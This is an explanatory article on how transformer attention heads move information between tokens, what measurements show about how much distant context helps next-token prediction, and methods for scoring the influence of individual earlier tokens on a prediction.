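# How attention heads learn which earlier tokens predict the next one

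## What an attention head does when a model predicts the next token

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier in the text to the point where the model makes its prediction. A large model has thousands of them. Training, rather than a programmer, determines which tokens each head draws information from, so researchers have to work this out afterwards.

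### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two models. Byte pair encoding, the method used to build that vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. How a word is split can also depend on what comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Short common words, such as those in "The keys to the cabinet", are normally one token each.

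The context is all the tokens before the one the model is predicting. The model uses the context to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a fairly high probability, "is" a lower one, and "giraffe" almost none.

Training scores these predictions by the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. A model that spread its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens would have a loss of about 12.2. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, over trillions of tokens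 for gpt-oss. The loss falls if a head makes the right token more probable, and at this stage training adjusts the head only to lower the loss.

### The residual stream

A lookup table (the embedding) turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with 2,880 entries in gpt-oss. Every position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each component of the model reads from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into logits.

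A model with only an embedding and an unembedding can at best reproduce how often one token follows another. For example, it can learn that "Obama" is likely after "Barack". After "The keys to the cabinet", it can use only "cabinet" to predict the next token. But the form of the verb depends on "keys", which is three positions back, in a different residual stream. The model needs an attention head to move that information to the position of "cabinet".

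### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four matrices of learned numbers. At every position it multiplies the stream by three of them, which gives three much shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query belongs to the position that is reading. The head compares it with the key of each position it can read, and the value is the content a position passes on when the head reads it. In gpt-oss, the query, key and value each have 64 entries, while the stream they are computed from has 2,880.

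For a reading position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including it, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This score is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to grow in size with the number of entries in each vector, $d$. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$, so with 64 entries a typical value would be around 8 or −8. They suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where its output barely changes when the scores change slightly, which makes the gradients used in training very small.

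Positions after $i$ get a score of minus infinity, which the next step turns into a weight of zero. This matters during training, when the model processes a whole text at once and predicts the next token at every position. Without the zero weights, a head at "cabinet" could copy "are" from the following position.

The softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

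If the text so far is "The keys to", a head at "to" might give "keys" a score of 2 and both "The" and "to" a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 for "keys" and 1 for each of the others, which sum to 9.39. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of about 0.79 for "keys" and 0.11 for each of the others.

A token with a score of 0 still gets some weight, and how much it gets depends on the other tokens' scores. If "keys" still scores 2 but there are 999 other tokens that score 0, its weight drops to 0.007. Its score would have to rise to about 8.2 to bring the weight back to 0.79. A head that picks one token out of a long context therefore needs a much larger gap between that token's score and the rest than a head with three tokens to choose from.

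The weights at each reading position add up to 1, so a head that follows this formula must put weight on some token even when none matches. In that case, the weight often goes to the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. The gpt-oss models change this formula by adding a learned term to the denominator in each head, so the weights on the actual tokens can add up to less than 1, even to almost 0.

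Last, the head mixes the value vectors in proportion to the weights. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the mix to the full width of the stream, and the head adds the result to what is already there:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose that one entry of the value vector is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for everything else. In the example the mix at "to" has 0.79 in that entry, and the stream at "to" now carries a mark that a plural noun came earlier, although "to" is neither singular nor plural. For all positions together, Vaswani and colleagues write the operation up to the mixing of values in one line, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices:

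$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues rearranged this formula without changing what it computes. Substitute the definitions of query, key and value, and the three vectors disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

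The first expression is the QK circuit, which takes the streams at two positions and returns a score, so it determines where the head attends. The second is the OV circuit, which takes the stream at one position and returns what the head adds if it attends there. The two circuits share no parameters. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output is a linear function of the streams that the head reads. In gpt-oss, each of the combined matrices would be 2,880 by 2,880 but have rank at most 64, so a single head can match on, or carry, only a small part of what a stream holds.

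This separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues observed in small models with a single attention layer. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". When the head attends to "keep", its OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at".

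### Layers, MLP blocks and position

Each layer has many heads, and each head adds its output to the stream independently of the others. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, or 2,304 in all, though groups of eight share their keys and values to save memory. Heads in the second layer read streams that the first layer has changed, so one head's output can enter another's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it makes induction heads possible. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In gpt-oss, every other layer limits its heads to a window of 128 tokens, so information from further back has to arrive through a layer without this limit or be relayed across several windows.

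MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks sit between the attention layers. An MLP block takes the stream at one position, multiplies it by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the same stream. It processes each position separately and moves nothing between them, so in a standard transformer, attention is the only way for a token at one position to affect the prediction at another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes MLP blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts. The blocks also contain most of the parameters. In the larger gpt-oss model, they account for 114.7 billion of 116.8 billion parameters, and attention accounts for less than 1 billion. The imbalance is more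 extreme than usual because that model has 128 alternative versions of each MLP block and uses four of them for any one token.

The formula so far doesn't account for word order. If the earlier tokens were shuffled, each would keep the same score in the first layer. Many current models supply the order through rotary position encoding, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* The head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because the query and key both turn, their dot product depends on their content and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. Each pair turns at its own speed, in the standard setting from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Over three tokens,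 the fastest pair turns almost half a circle and the slowest barely moves. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found that heads which attend by position alone, such as one that always attends to the previous token, rely on the fastest pairs. They suspect that the slow pairs serve to match content. They also argued that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance, contrary to a common belief that the rotation makes attention fade with distance.

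Not all models use rotary encoding or the standard head. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) lists one of IBM's Granite 4.0 models as having no position encoding in its full-attention layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) suggests that such designs work because neighbouring, more local layers leave traces of relative position in the stream. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) survey layers that compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, from which a model cannot recover an individual token. But when they compared eleven of the strongest open-weight models, they found that direct retrieval of separate tokens remained in use.

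### Four meanings of "dependency"

People who say that a prediction depends on an earlier token may mean any of four things. The phrase "The keys to the cabinet", followed by "are", helps distinguish them. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used it to test whether neural networks learn grammar. The heads and figures in the table, and the cases based on them, are invented and are not findings about a real model.

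| Sense | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency in the text | Knowing the earlier token makes the later one easier to predict | "keys" is plural, which makes "are" likelier than "is" |
| Influence | Removing or replacing the earlier token changes the model's prediction | With "key" in place of "keys", the probability of "are" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 |
| Attention weight | The share that a head gives to the earlier position | At "cabinet", one head gives "keys" a weight of 0.65 (a score of 2 against four zeros) |
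| Route | The path by which the information reaches the output | That head copies "plural" into the stream at "cabinet", and a later MLP block raises "are" |

In English, "keys" predicts "are" whether or not a model has learned the link. A model may fail to learn it if training stops too early or if no chain of heads reaches back as far as the subject. Changing "keys" to "key" would then not change the model's output.

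An earlier token can also influence the prediction without a matching link to the next token, as "cabinet" can here. It has no grammatical bearing on the verb, but the noun nearest to a verb is often its subject, so a model that relies on this regularity will shift towards "is" because of "cabinet". Linzen and colleagues measured errors of this type in an LSTM, a recurrent network from the generation before transformers, which they had trained to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. With plural subjects, it was wrong about 1% of the time when no noun came between the subject and the verb, and 5.4% of the time when the last noun between them was singular. These rates don't describe current models. A singular noun by itself does make "is" likelier, so "cabinet" lacks a statistical link to the verb's number only once the subject is known to be "keys".

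A large attention weight on a token does not guarantee that the token helps the prediction. The head in the table could put 0.65 on "keys" but have an OV circuit that copies something useless for predicting the verb "are", such as the first letter of "keys". Or the value vector at that position could be close to zero. Elhage and colleagues report that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing matches, and that the value vectors there are small. They therefore prefer to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, which shows how large a vector the head moves from each position.

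Suppose the head at "cabinet" gives "keys" no weight. In an earlier layer, a head at "to" attended to "keys" and added the plural mark to the residual stream at that position, as in the worked example. The later head puts its weight on "to" and picks up the mark. A plot of the later head's weights would show the weight on "to", even though "keys" determines the verb.

A token can affect the prediction without supplying any of the content that reaches the output. An early head might use "to" to mark "cabinet" as the object of a preposition, and this mark might change the key at "cabinet" so that a later head that attends to subjects gives "cabinet" a low score. "To" would then have acted through the QK circuit, by reducing the later head's attention to the wrong noun.

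To find out which of these routes the model uses, a researcher has to intervene inside it, for example by switching off the head at "to" and checking whether "are" is still more probable than "is". Replacing a word in the input isn't enough, because the prediction changes whichever route the model uses. Barez and colleagues make the same point about methods that rank input tokens by importance, which show which tokens matter but not how the model uses them.

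## How far back text helps to predict the next token

Training adjusts attention heads only to lower the loss, so they can learn to read from far back only if distant text makes the next token easier to predict. How much distant text helps depends on how strongly the next token depends on it and how much of that dependency the model picks up, and most measurements don't separate these two factors.

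### Conditional entropy and the loss

The conditional entropy given the last $n$ tokens is the loss of an ideal predictor, one that sees those $n$ tokens and knows the true probability $p$ of every continuation:

$$H_n = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-n}, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions in the text. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely at every position, and 0 if the next token is always certain. More context cannot raise the entropy, because the ideal predictor could ignore the extra tokens. If $H_{1000}$ is lower than $H_{100}$, the tokens between 100 and 1,000 back contain information about the next token that the nearest 100 lack.

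Nobody knows $p$ for English, and counting doesn't help, because most strings of even twenty tokens occur nowhere else. Researchers use a model's probabilities $q$ instead. The model's loss is then

$$L_n = H_n + D_n, \qquad D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] \ge 0$$

where $D_n$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's errors. Suppose one token follows 70% of the time and another 30%. The entropy is 0.61. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76, so $D_n$ is 0.15. Because $D_n$ is never negative, the loss is an upper bound on the entropy. But when the loss falls with more context, the bound doesn't show whether $H_n$ fell, or $D_n$, or both.

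Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text, thought the entropy of English levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four language models on web pages and found that it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. It also kept falling on Wikipedia articles but levelled off on poetry. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, which accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. In the one model they trained themselves, predictions from long contexts improved later in training than predictions from short ones.

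### Truncating and shuffling the distant text

Researchers test what distant text contributes by changing it and measuring the loss again. Truncation gives the model only the last $n$ tokens. Shuffling keeps the distant words but puts them in random order. If shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, the order of the distant words did not help prediction. If shuffling raises the loss as much as truncation does, the distant words did not help without their order.

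*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) applied both methods to LSTMs. Adding context beyond about 200 tokens changed the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only about 1%. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing it with text from elsewhere raised the loss. So at that distance, the networks used which words had occurred but not their order.

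A model that has never seen scrambled text may do badly on it even if the scrambling removed nothing the model could use. For this reason, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new transformer on each kind of altered text. They then calculated what share of the benefit of the extra context each alteration removed:

$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{truncated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

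They altered a 512-token passage of Wikipedia text, leaving 256 to 512 intact tokens between it and the token to predict. Shuffling all the words removed 84% of the passage's benefit to prediction, shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55%, and shuffling whole sentences removed only 14%. So word order mattered much further back than in the LSTMs, but mostly the order within sentences. Replacing the passage with earlier text from the same article removed 69%, so the benefit did not come from the topic alone. The total benefit was small, since going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

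In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a transformer that accepts 8,192 tokens on books published before 1919. Its average loss stopped falling once it had about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling the text further back than that made no notable difference. Longer context did keep lowering the loss on a small set of tokens, such as words that last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back. In one novel, Sun and colleagues changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens before the real "Chapter V", and the loss on the "V" in the real heading rose by more than 10. Only the top two of the model's 22 layers could select distant tokens by their content, so the plateau may have come from the model's design rather than from the books.

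### Which tokens gain from distant text

Later models gain from much longer contexts. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six books from the same collection. The paper labels its measure perplexity, but its formula gives the loss. The loss of one model, Yi-6B-200K, fell with every doubling of the context, from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens to 2.015 with 64,000. That drop makes the right token about 9% more probable on (geometric) average.

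This average includes both gains and losses. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, the right token became more probable in about 55% of the cases where its probability changed, and less probable in the rest. From 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, only 52% or 53% of the changes were gains. Hu and colleagues conclude that a large part of the text benefits from distant context. But many of the gains may be random shifts, since the split is so close to even, and these percentages don't show how large the gains were.

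Far fewer tokens pass a stricter test. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, argue that only a small part of any text clearly needs long context, and that averaging the loss over all tokens hides that part. They identify these tokens by comparing a reference model's loss on each token given the full context with its loss given only a nearby chunk. In the version that *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses, a token counts if the full context lowers its loss by more than 2 and brings it below 2, which means its probability must rise more than sevenfold and end above 0.135.

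In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, and searched for the shortest stretch of recent text that still gave a correct and confident prediction. For 75–80% of these tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. But this leaves out every token that the model got wrong or was unsure about, which may be where distant text matters most. The test also requires only the model's first choice to stay the same when earlier text is removed. For Llama 3 on government reports, 96 tokens were enough in 75% of cases by this test, but in only 36% when the whole probability distribution had to stay close to the one with full context. Distant text often changes the probabilities of other tokens without changing which token is most likely.

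The studies agree only in part on which kinds of words gain from more context. Hu and colleagues found the largest gains on nouns and adjectives, and larger gains on the first token of a split word than on later ones. Earlier, Sun and colleagues found that the later tokens of split words kept gaining up to about 5,000 tokens of context. Vakilian and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between first and later tokens, and found that adjectives and adverbs needed slightly more context than nouns and verbs. The measures differ enough to explain these disagreements. A few large gains on names can produce an average fall in loss beyond 2,000 tokens, while the shortest sufficient context depends on tokens the model already predicts well.

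Repetition is the most consistent factor. For each token, Hu and colleagues counted how often the five-token sequence ending in it occurred in the newly added text, relative to the text the model already had. The higher this relative count, the more the loss on the token tended to fall, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. Induction heads could produce this gain, because they raise the probability of whichever token followed the current one earlier in the text.

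### How the benefit of word order falls with distance

These studies compare a few context lengths, which leaves the shape of the decline between them unclear. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured it for word order in particular, with a quantity called the persistence function. The procedure starts with a passage of 30 tokens in the middle of a document. A language model, which serves as the measuring instrument or probe, computes the passage's perplexity with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens of preceding context. It then does the same with those context tokens in random order. When the context grows from $a$ to $b$ tokens, the gain per added token is

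$$m = \frac{\text{perplexity}_a - \text{perplexity}_b}{b - a}$$

and the persistence function is the gain with intact context minus the gain with shuffled context:

$$P(d) = m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{ab}$$

Suppose lengthening the context from 64 to 128 tokens lowers the perplexity by 1.6 with intact text and by 0.32 with shuffled text. The gains per added token are 0.025 and 0.005, so their difference, $P$, is 0.020 at a distance of about 90 tokens.

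Barenholtz applied this to 449 documents in ten collections, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main probe, and fitted a power law, $P(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, to each collection. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gain per token falls with distance. At $\alpha = 1$, the gain halves whenever the distance doubles.

| Collection | Documents | Exponent α (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 60 | 1.05 (0.90–1.33) |
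| English news | 60 | 1.16 (0.98–1.37) |
| English conversation | 26 | 1.20 (0.82–1.53) |
| TED talks, English | 60 | 0.97 (0.87–1.11) |
| TED talks, German | 60 | 1.03 (0.93–1.16) |
| TED talks, French | 31 | 1.31 (1.02–1.57) |
| TED talks, Russian | 60 | 1.02 (0.94–1.13) |
| TED talks, Turkish | 12 | 0.75 (0.37–1.02) |
| Japanese literary prose | 42 | 0.98 (0.84–1.15) |
| Finnish literary prose | 38 | 0.93 (0.77–1.07) |

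The mean exponent is 1.04, close to a decline of $1/d$. Part of the spread is noise from using a single random shuffle. When Barenholtz averaged over 20 shuffles on a smaller sample, the French exponent fell from 1.43 to 1.16, the Turkish one rose from 0.75 to 0.90, and the mean stayed at 1.04. A power law fitted better than the alternatives in eight of the ten collections, and better than an exponential decay in all ten. But each fit uses only seven points, so other slowly falling curves remain possible. Mistral-7B, the second probe, gave a comparable decline on the collections that Barenholtz ran through both.

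A decline of $1/d$ has a simple consequence. A single token 100 back contributes a tenth as much as one 10 back, but the band from 100 to 1,000 has ten times as many tokens as the band from 10 to 100. The two effects cancel. In general, the total over any band from $D$ to $10D$ is

$$\int_{D}^{10D} \frac{C}{x}\,dx = C \ln 10$$

which doesn't depend on $D$. For other exponents, substituting $x = 10u$ gives the ratio between one band and the band before it:

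$$\int_{10D}^{100D} C x^{-\alpha}\,dx \;=\; 10^{\,1-\alpha} \int_{D}^{10D} C u^{-\alpha}\,du$$

For perplexity, $\alpha = 1.04$ and the ratio is 0.91, so the bands contribute nearly equally. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis in log-probability units, which are the units of the loss, the mean exponent was 1.18. The ratio is then $10^{-0.18}$, or 0.66, so each further band contributes about two thirds as much as the one before it. Because training minimizes the loss, 1.18 is the better guide to what a head could gain by reading further back. By this measure, distant text still contributes a good deal in total, although each distant token contributes very little.

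Only two full bands lie within the fitted range. Barenholtz left out distances below 10 tokens, because shuffling one or two tokens means little. Including the next shorter interval, at about 6 tokens, lowers the mean exponent to 0.89.

To test whether the law is specific to language, Barenholtz ran the same procedure on biological sequences, using models trained on them. In human DNA, the effect was about a hundred times weaker than in language and didn't fall steadily. Proteins showed real long-range effects, but a power law fitted them poorly, and the exponent changed from 1.07 with a small model to 0.74 with a larger one. The difference in strength between DNA and language is hard to interpret because perplexity is on a different scale for DNA, where random guessing among the four letters gives a value of only 4. The difference in shape is better evidence, although the models may not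 be good enough to measure it reliably. On unseen proteins, their perplexity was between 15 and 16, while random guessing among the twenty amino acids would give 20.

### Does a falling loss show that a model uses long-range structure?

A loss that falls with more context does not by itself show that the model uses long-range structure. Barenholtz tested Llama and Mistral on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which contain no dependencies. Perplexity still fell as the context grew, with a slope on logarithmic axes of about −1.27 for Llama and −1.34 for Mistral, similar to the slopes on real text.

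In these sequences $H_n$ is the same at every context length, so the whole fall must come from $D_n$. Presumably the models start with probabilities suited to ordinary text and spread them more evenly as they read more random tokens. Adapting to the kind of text in this way requires reading the context but no link between particular tokens. The persistence function was close to zero on these sequences at every distance, because the models can adapt to the shuffled context in the same way and the subtraction removes the effect.

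$D_n$ can also fall on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues found that longer contexts made the models more confident, even about tokens they got wrong. If a model is underconfident with a short context, the extra confidence lowers its loss even if the longer context adds no information about the next token.

The random sequences weaken an argument by Scheibner and colleagues. They reason that if no dependency in English reached beyond some distance, the loss would stop falling there, so its continued fall is evidence of direct links across nearly 10,000 characters. That reasoning holds for $H_n$, but the loss also includes $D_n$. In three of their four models, the average uncertainty of the predictions closely matched the loss, as it would if $D_n$ were near zero, though they point out that a match could have other causes.

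Scheibner and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a model. In large collections of web pages, knowing one character gives a little information about another thousands of characters away. This dependency may be indirect, because links between neighbouring characters can carry over long distances step by step. A shared topic could also produce it, in which case the loss would fall because a longer text makes the topic clearer. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives a related explanation, in which the slow decline reflects remaining uncertainty about the grammar that produced the text. Scheibner and colleagues think a topic alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because where the loss shows no plateau, text on a known topic would need to have less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

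Subtracting the shuffled baseline has its own drawbacks. A character's name that returns after 800 tokens is a long-range dependency, but the name survives shuffling, so the subtraction removes much of its effect from $P(d)$. The probes were also not trained on shuffled text, so O'Connor and Andreas's objection applies, and some of the measured benefit of order may come from unfamiliar input hurting the probes' predictions. Because Barenholtz shuffled the whole context, the words originally nearest the passage move further from it as the context grows.

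To check this last effect, Barenholtz shuffled only the newly added stretch and left all nearer text in place. The benefit of order was still positive but fell faster, with an exponent of about 1.3 and a downward bend. When whole sentences were shuffled, their order hardly mattered beyond about 100 tokens, and most of the remaining benefit came from keeping the words in intact sentences. O'Connor and Andreas had found the same contrast with retrained models, so unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain it. A model can therefore benefit from a sentence 500 tokens back without using its position among the other sentences.

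Both language probes are transformers, so a property shared by transformers could still affect the shape of the curve. Barenholtz suggests repeating the measurement with other architectures, such as state-space models. The measurements also stop near 1,000 tokens, far short of the context lengths that current models accept.

The figures from Hu and colleagues provide a rough check at longer distances. Under a $1/d$ law, every doubling of the context would lower the loss by the same amount. With an exponent of 1.18, each doubling would lower it by 88% as much as the one before. As the context of Yi-6B-200K doubled repeatedly from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, the loss fell by 0.027, 0.023, 0.018, 0.013 and 0.009. The last drop is a third of the first, whereas an exponent of 1.18 would make it about 60%. Part of the shortfall arises because tokens near the start of a book have no earlier text left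 to add. The figures also include the benefit of the words themselves, not just their order, and the model may use distant text poorly. Still, they provide no evidence that the near-equal bands continue beyond 2,000 tokens.

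## Measuring how much one earlier token changes a prediction

Truncating or shuffling text across whole corpora gives average effects. To study a single prediction, researchers score each earlier token by its influence on that prediction and colour the tokens with higher scores darker. Several methods produce these coloured texts, and the meaning of a dark token depends on the method.

### Removing or replacing one token

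The most direct method, erasure, runs the model on the full context $x$ and again with one token $s$ deleted, and compares the probabilities $q$ of the next word $w$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log q(w \mid x) - \log q(w \mid x_{\setminus s})$$

A dark cell means the model gives $w$ a lower probability when only that token is missing. A negative score means $w$ becomes more probable without the token. Scoring a context of 1,000 tokens takes 1,001 runs.

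Researchers can also replace the token, and the score then depends on the replacement. In the invented example from the first section, changing "keys" to "key" in "The keys to the cabinet" lowered the probability of "are" from 0.6 to 0.1, a score of ln 6, or 1.79. Changing "keys" to "papers" would give a score close to 0, because "papers" is also plural and "are" would stay about as probable as before. Deleting "keys" leaves "The to the cabinet", which removes the noun as well as its grammatical number.

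### Context length probing

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, lengthen the context one token at a time. Write $q_c$ for the model's probabilities given the last $c$ tokens, and $q_{\max}$ for those given the longest context, which was 1,023 tokens in their experiments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the two differ:

$$D(c) = \sum_{w} q_{\max}(w)\,\log\frac{q_{\max}(w)}{q_c(w)}$$

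The divergence $D(c)$ is 0 when a context of $c$ tokens gives the same probabilities as the longest context. The score of the token $c$ positions back is how much the divergence drops when that token is added to the context, $D(c-1) - D(c)$. Cífka and Liutkus compare whole distributions because the word that came next is often one of several plausible continuations.

A dark cell means that extending the context back to include this token, in addition to the text after it, brought the prediction closer to the full-context prediction. In one example, an owl swoops through a dining room, and a few sentences later the text mentions a woman "mortally afraid of birds". For the prediction of "birds", the divergence drops sharply when "owl" and "swoop" are added to the context. A token that only repeats what the later text already makes clear gets a score near 0, even if it would have been informative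 alone.

This method records the change in the prediction at every context length, whereas Vakilian and colleagues searched for the shortest context that was good enough. The method needs about one run per token of the document, because each run on a stretch of text gives predictions at every position, each with a different amount of context.

Cífka and Liutkus tested three models, with 117 million to 6.1 billion parameters, on eight English documents. The average size of the scores fell with distance roughly as a power law, much like the benefit of word order in Barenholtz's measurements. For most parts of speech, the largest model's loss levelled off with 16 to 64 tokens of context. Names were the exception. They were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but the loss on them kept falling with more context, and from 162 tokens on it was lower than the loss on common nouns.

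### Splitting the logits by input token

Erasure and context length probing both change the input. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, instead take apart the computation that the model performed on the intact text. At every position they keep a separate vector for each input token, plus one for constants that belong to no token, and these vectors always add up to the actual residual stream. At the start, each position holds only the vector of its own token. Each part of the model then has to process the vectors separately:

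1. In an attention head, they keep the attention weights at their actual values. This makes the head linear, so each token's vector passes through independently.
2. Before each block, the model rescales the stream. They divide every token's vector by the same number, which they compute from the whole stream.
3. In an MLP block, they replace the nonlinear function with its tangent line at the value it actually received. The line's slope applies to each token's vector, and its intercept goes to the constants.

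At the end, the logits $z$ are a sum of one contribution $z_k$ per input token and a constant term $b$. To score token $k$, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution and recompute the probability of the next word:

$$z = \sum_k z_k + b, \qquad \Delta\text{LP}_k = \log_2 \text{softmax}(z)_w - \log_2 \text{softmax}(z - z_k)_w$$

Suppose "are" and "is" were the only words in the vocabulary. "Keys" adds 3 to the lead of "are" over "is", and "cabinet" subtracts 1. The lead is therefore 2, which gives "are" a probability of 0.88. Without the contribution of "keys", the lead would be −1 and the probability would be 0.27, so ΔLP for "keys" is 1.7 bits.

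The contributions in the decomposition add up exactly to the model's logits. But ΔLP can differ from the effect of deleting the token, because it is computed with the attention weights from when the token was present. In the first section, "to" helped the prediction by reducing a later head's attention to "cabinet". The decomposition holds that reduced weight fixed, so ΔLP for "to" doesn't include this effect.

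There is more than one exact way to divide the logits. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attention weights fixed too, but divides the output of each MLP entry among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector activates that entry. This can give a token a different share of the same total. In prompts for Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking tokens chosen by gradients or attention weights. When Hong and colleagues kept only each method's highest-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

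### Which earlier words have the most influence

Oh and Schuler used ΔLP to find out what kinds of words influence predictions most. They tested OPT-125M, a small open model with about 125 million parameters, on English news, broadcasts, phone conversations, blogs and Bible text. Annotators had marked the grammar and coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing) in these texts. For each predicted word, Oh and Schuler kept only the earlier word with the highest ΔLP, which gave 162,882 pairs.

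They then fitted a regression to the ΔLP values. It started from the predicted word's position, its log-probability and the distance between the two words. They added four properties of the pair one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most. Two of these properties measure how habitually the words go together, by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

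This is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and high for pairs such as "wedding" and "groom".

| Property of the pair, in order of entry | Improvement in log-likelihood | Coefficient per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PMI as neighbouring words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| PMI within the same document | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Coreference | 26 | 0.12 |

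The two measures of word pairing account for 82% of the total improvement, and Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on habitual pairings. Entering these measures first inflates their share somewhat, because they get credit for any improvement that syntax could also explain. Many habitual pairs, such as an adjective and its noun, are also syntactically related. In the final regression, the coefficient for syntax is not far below those for pairing. The regression compares only the top-scoring words, so it helps explain why some of them have a larger ΔLP than others, but not why each one scored higher than the other words in its context.

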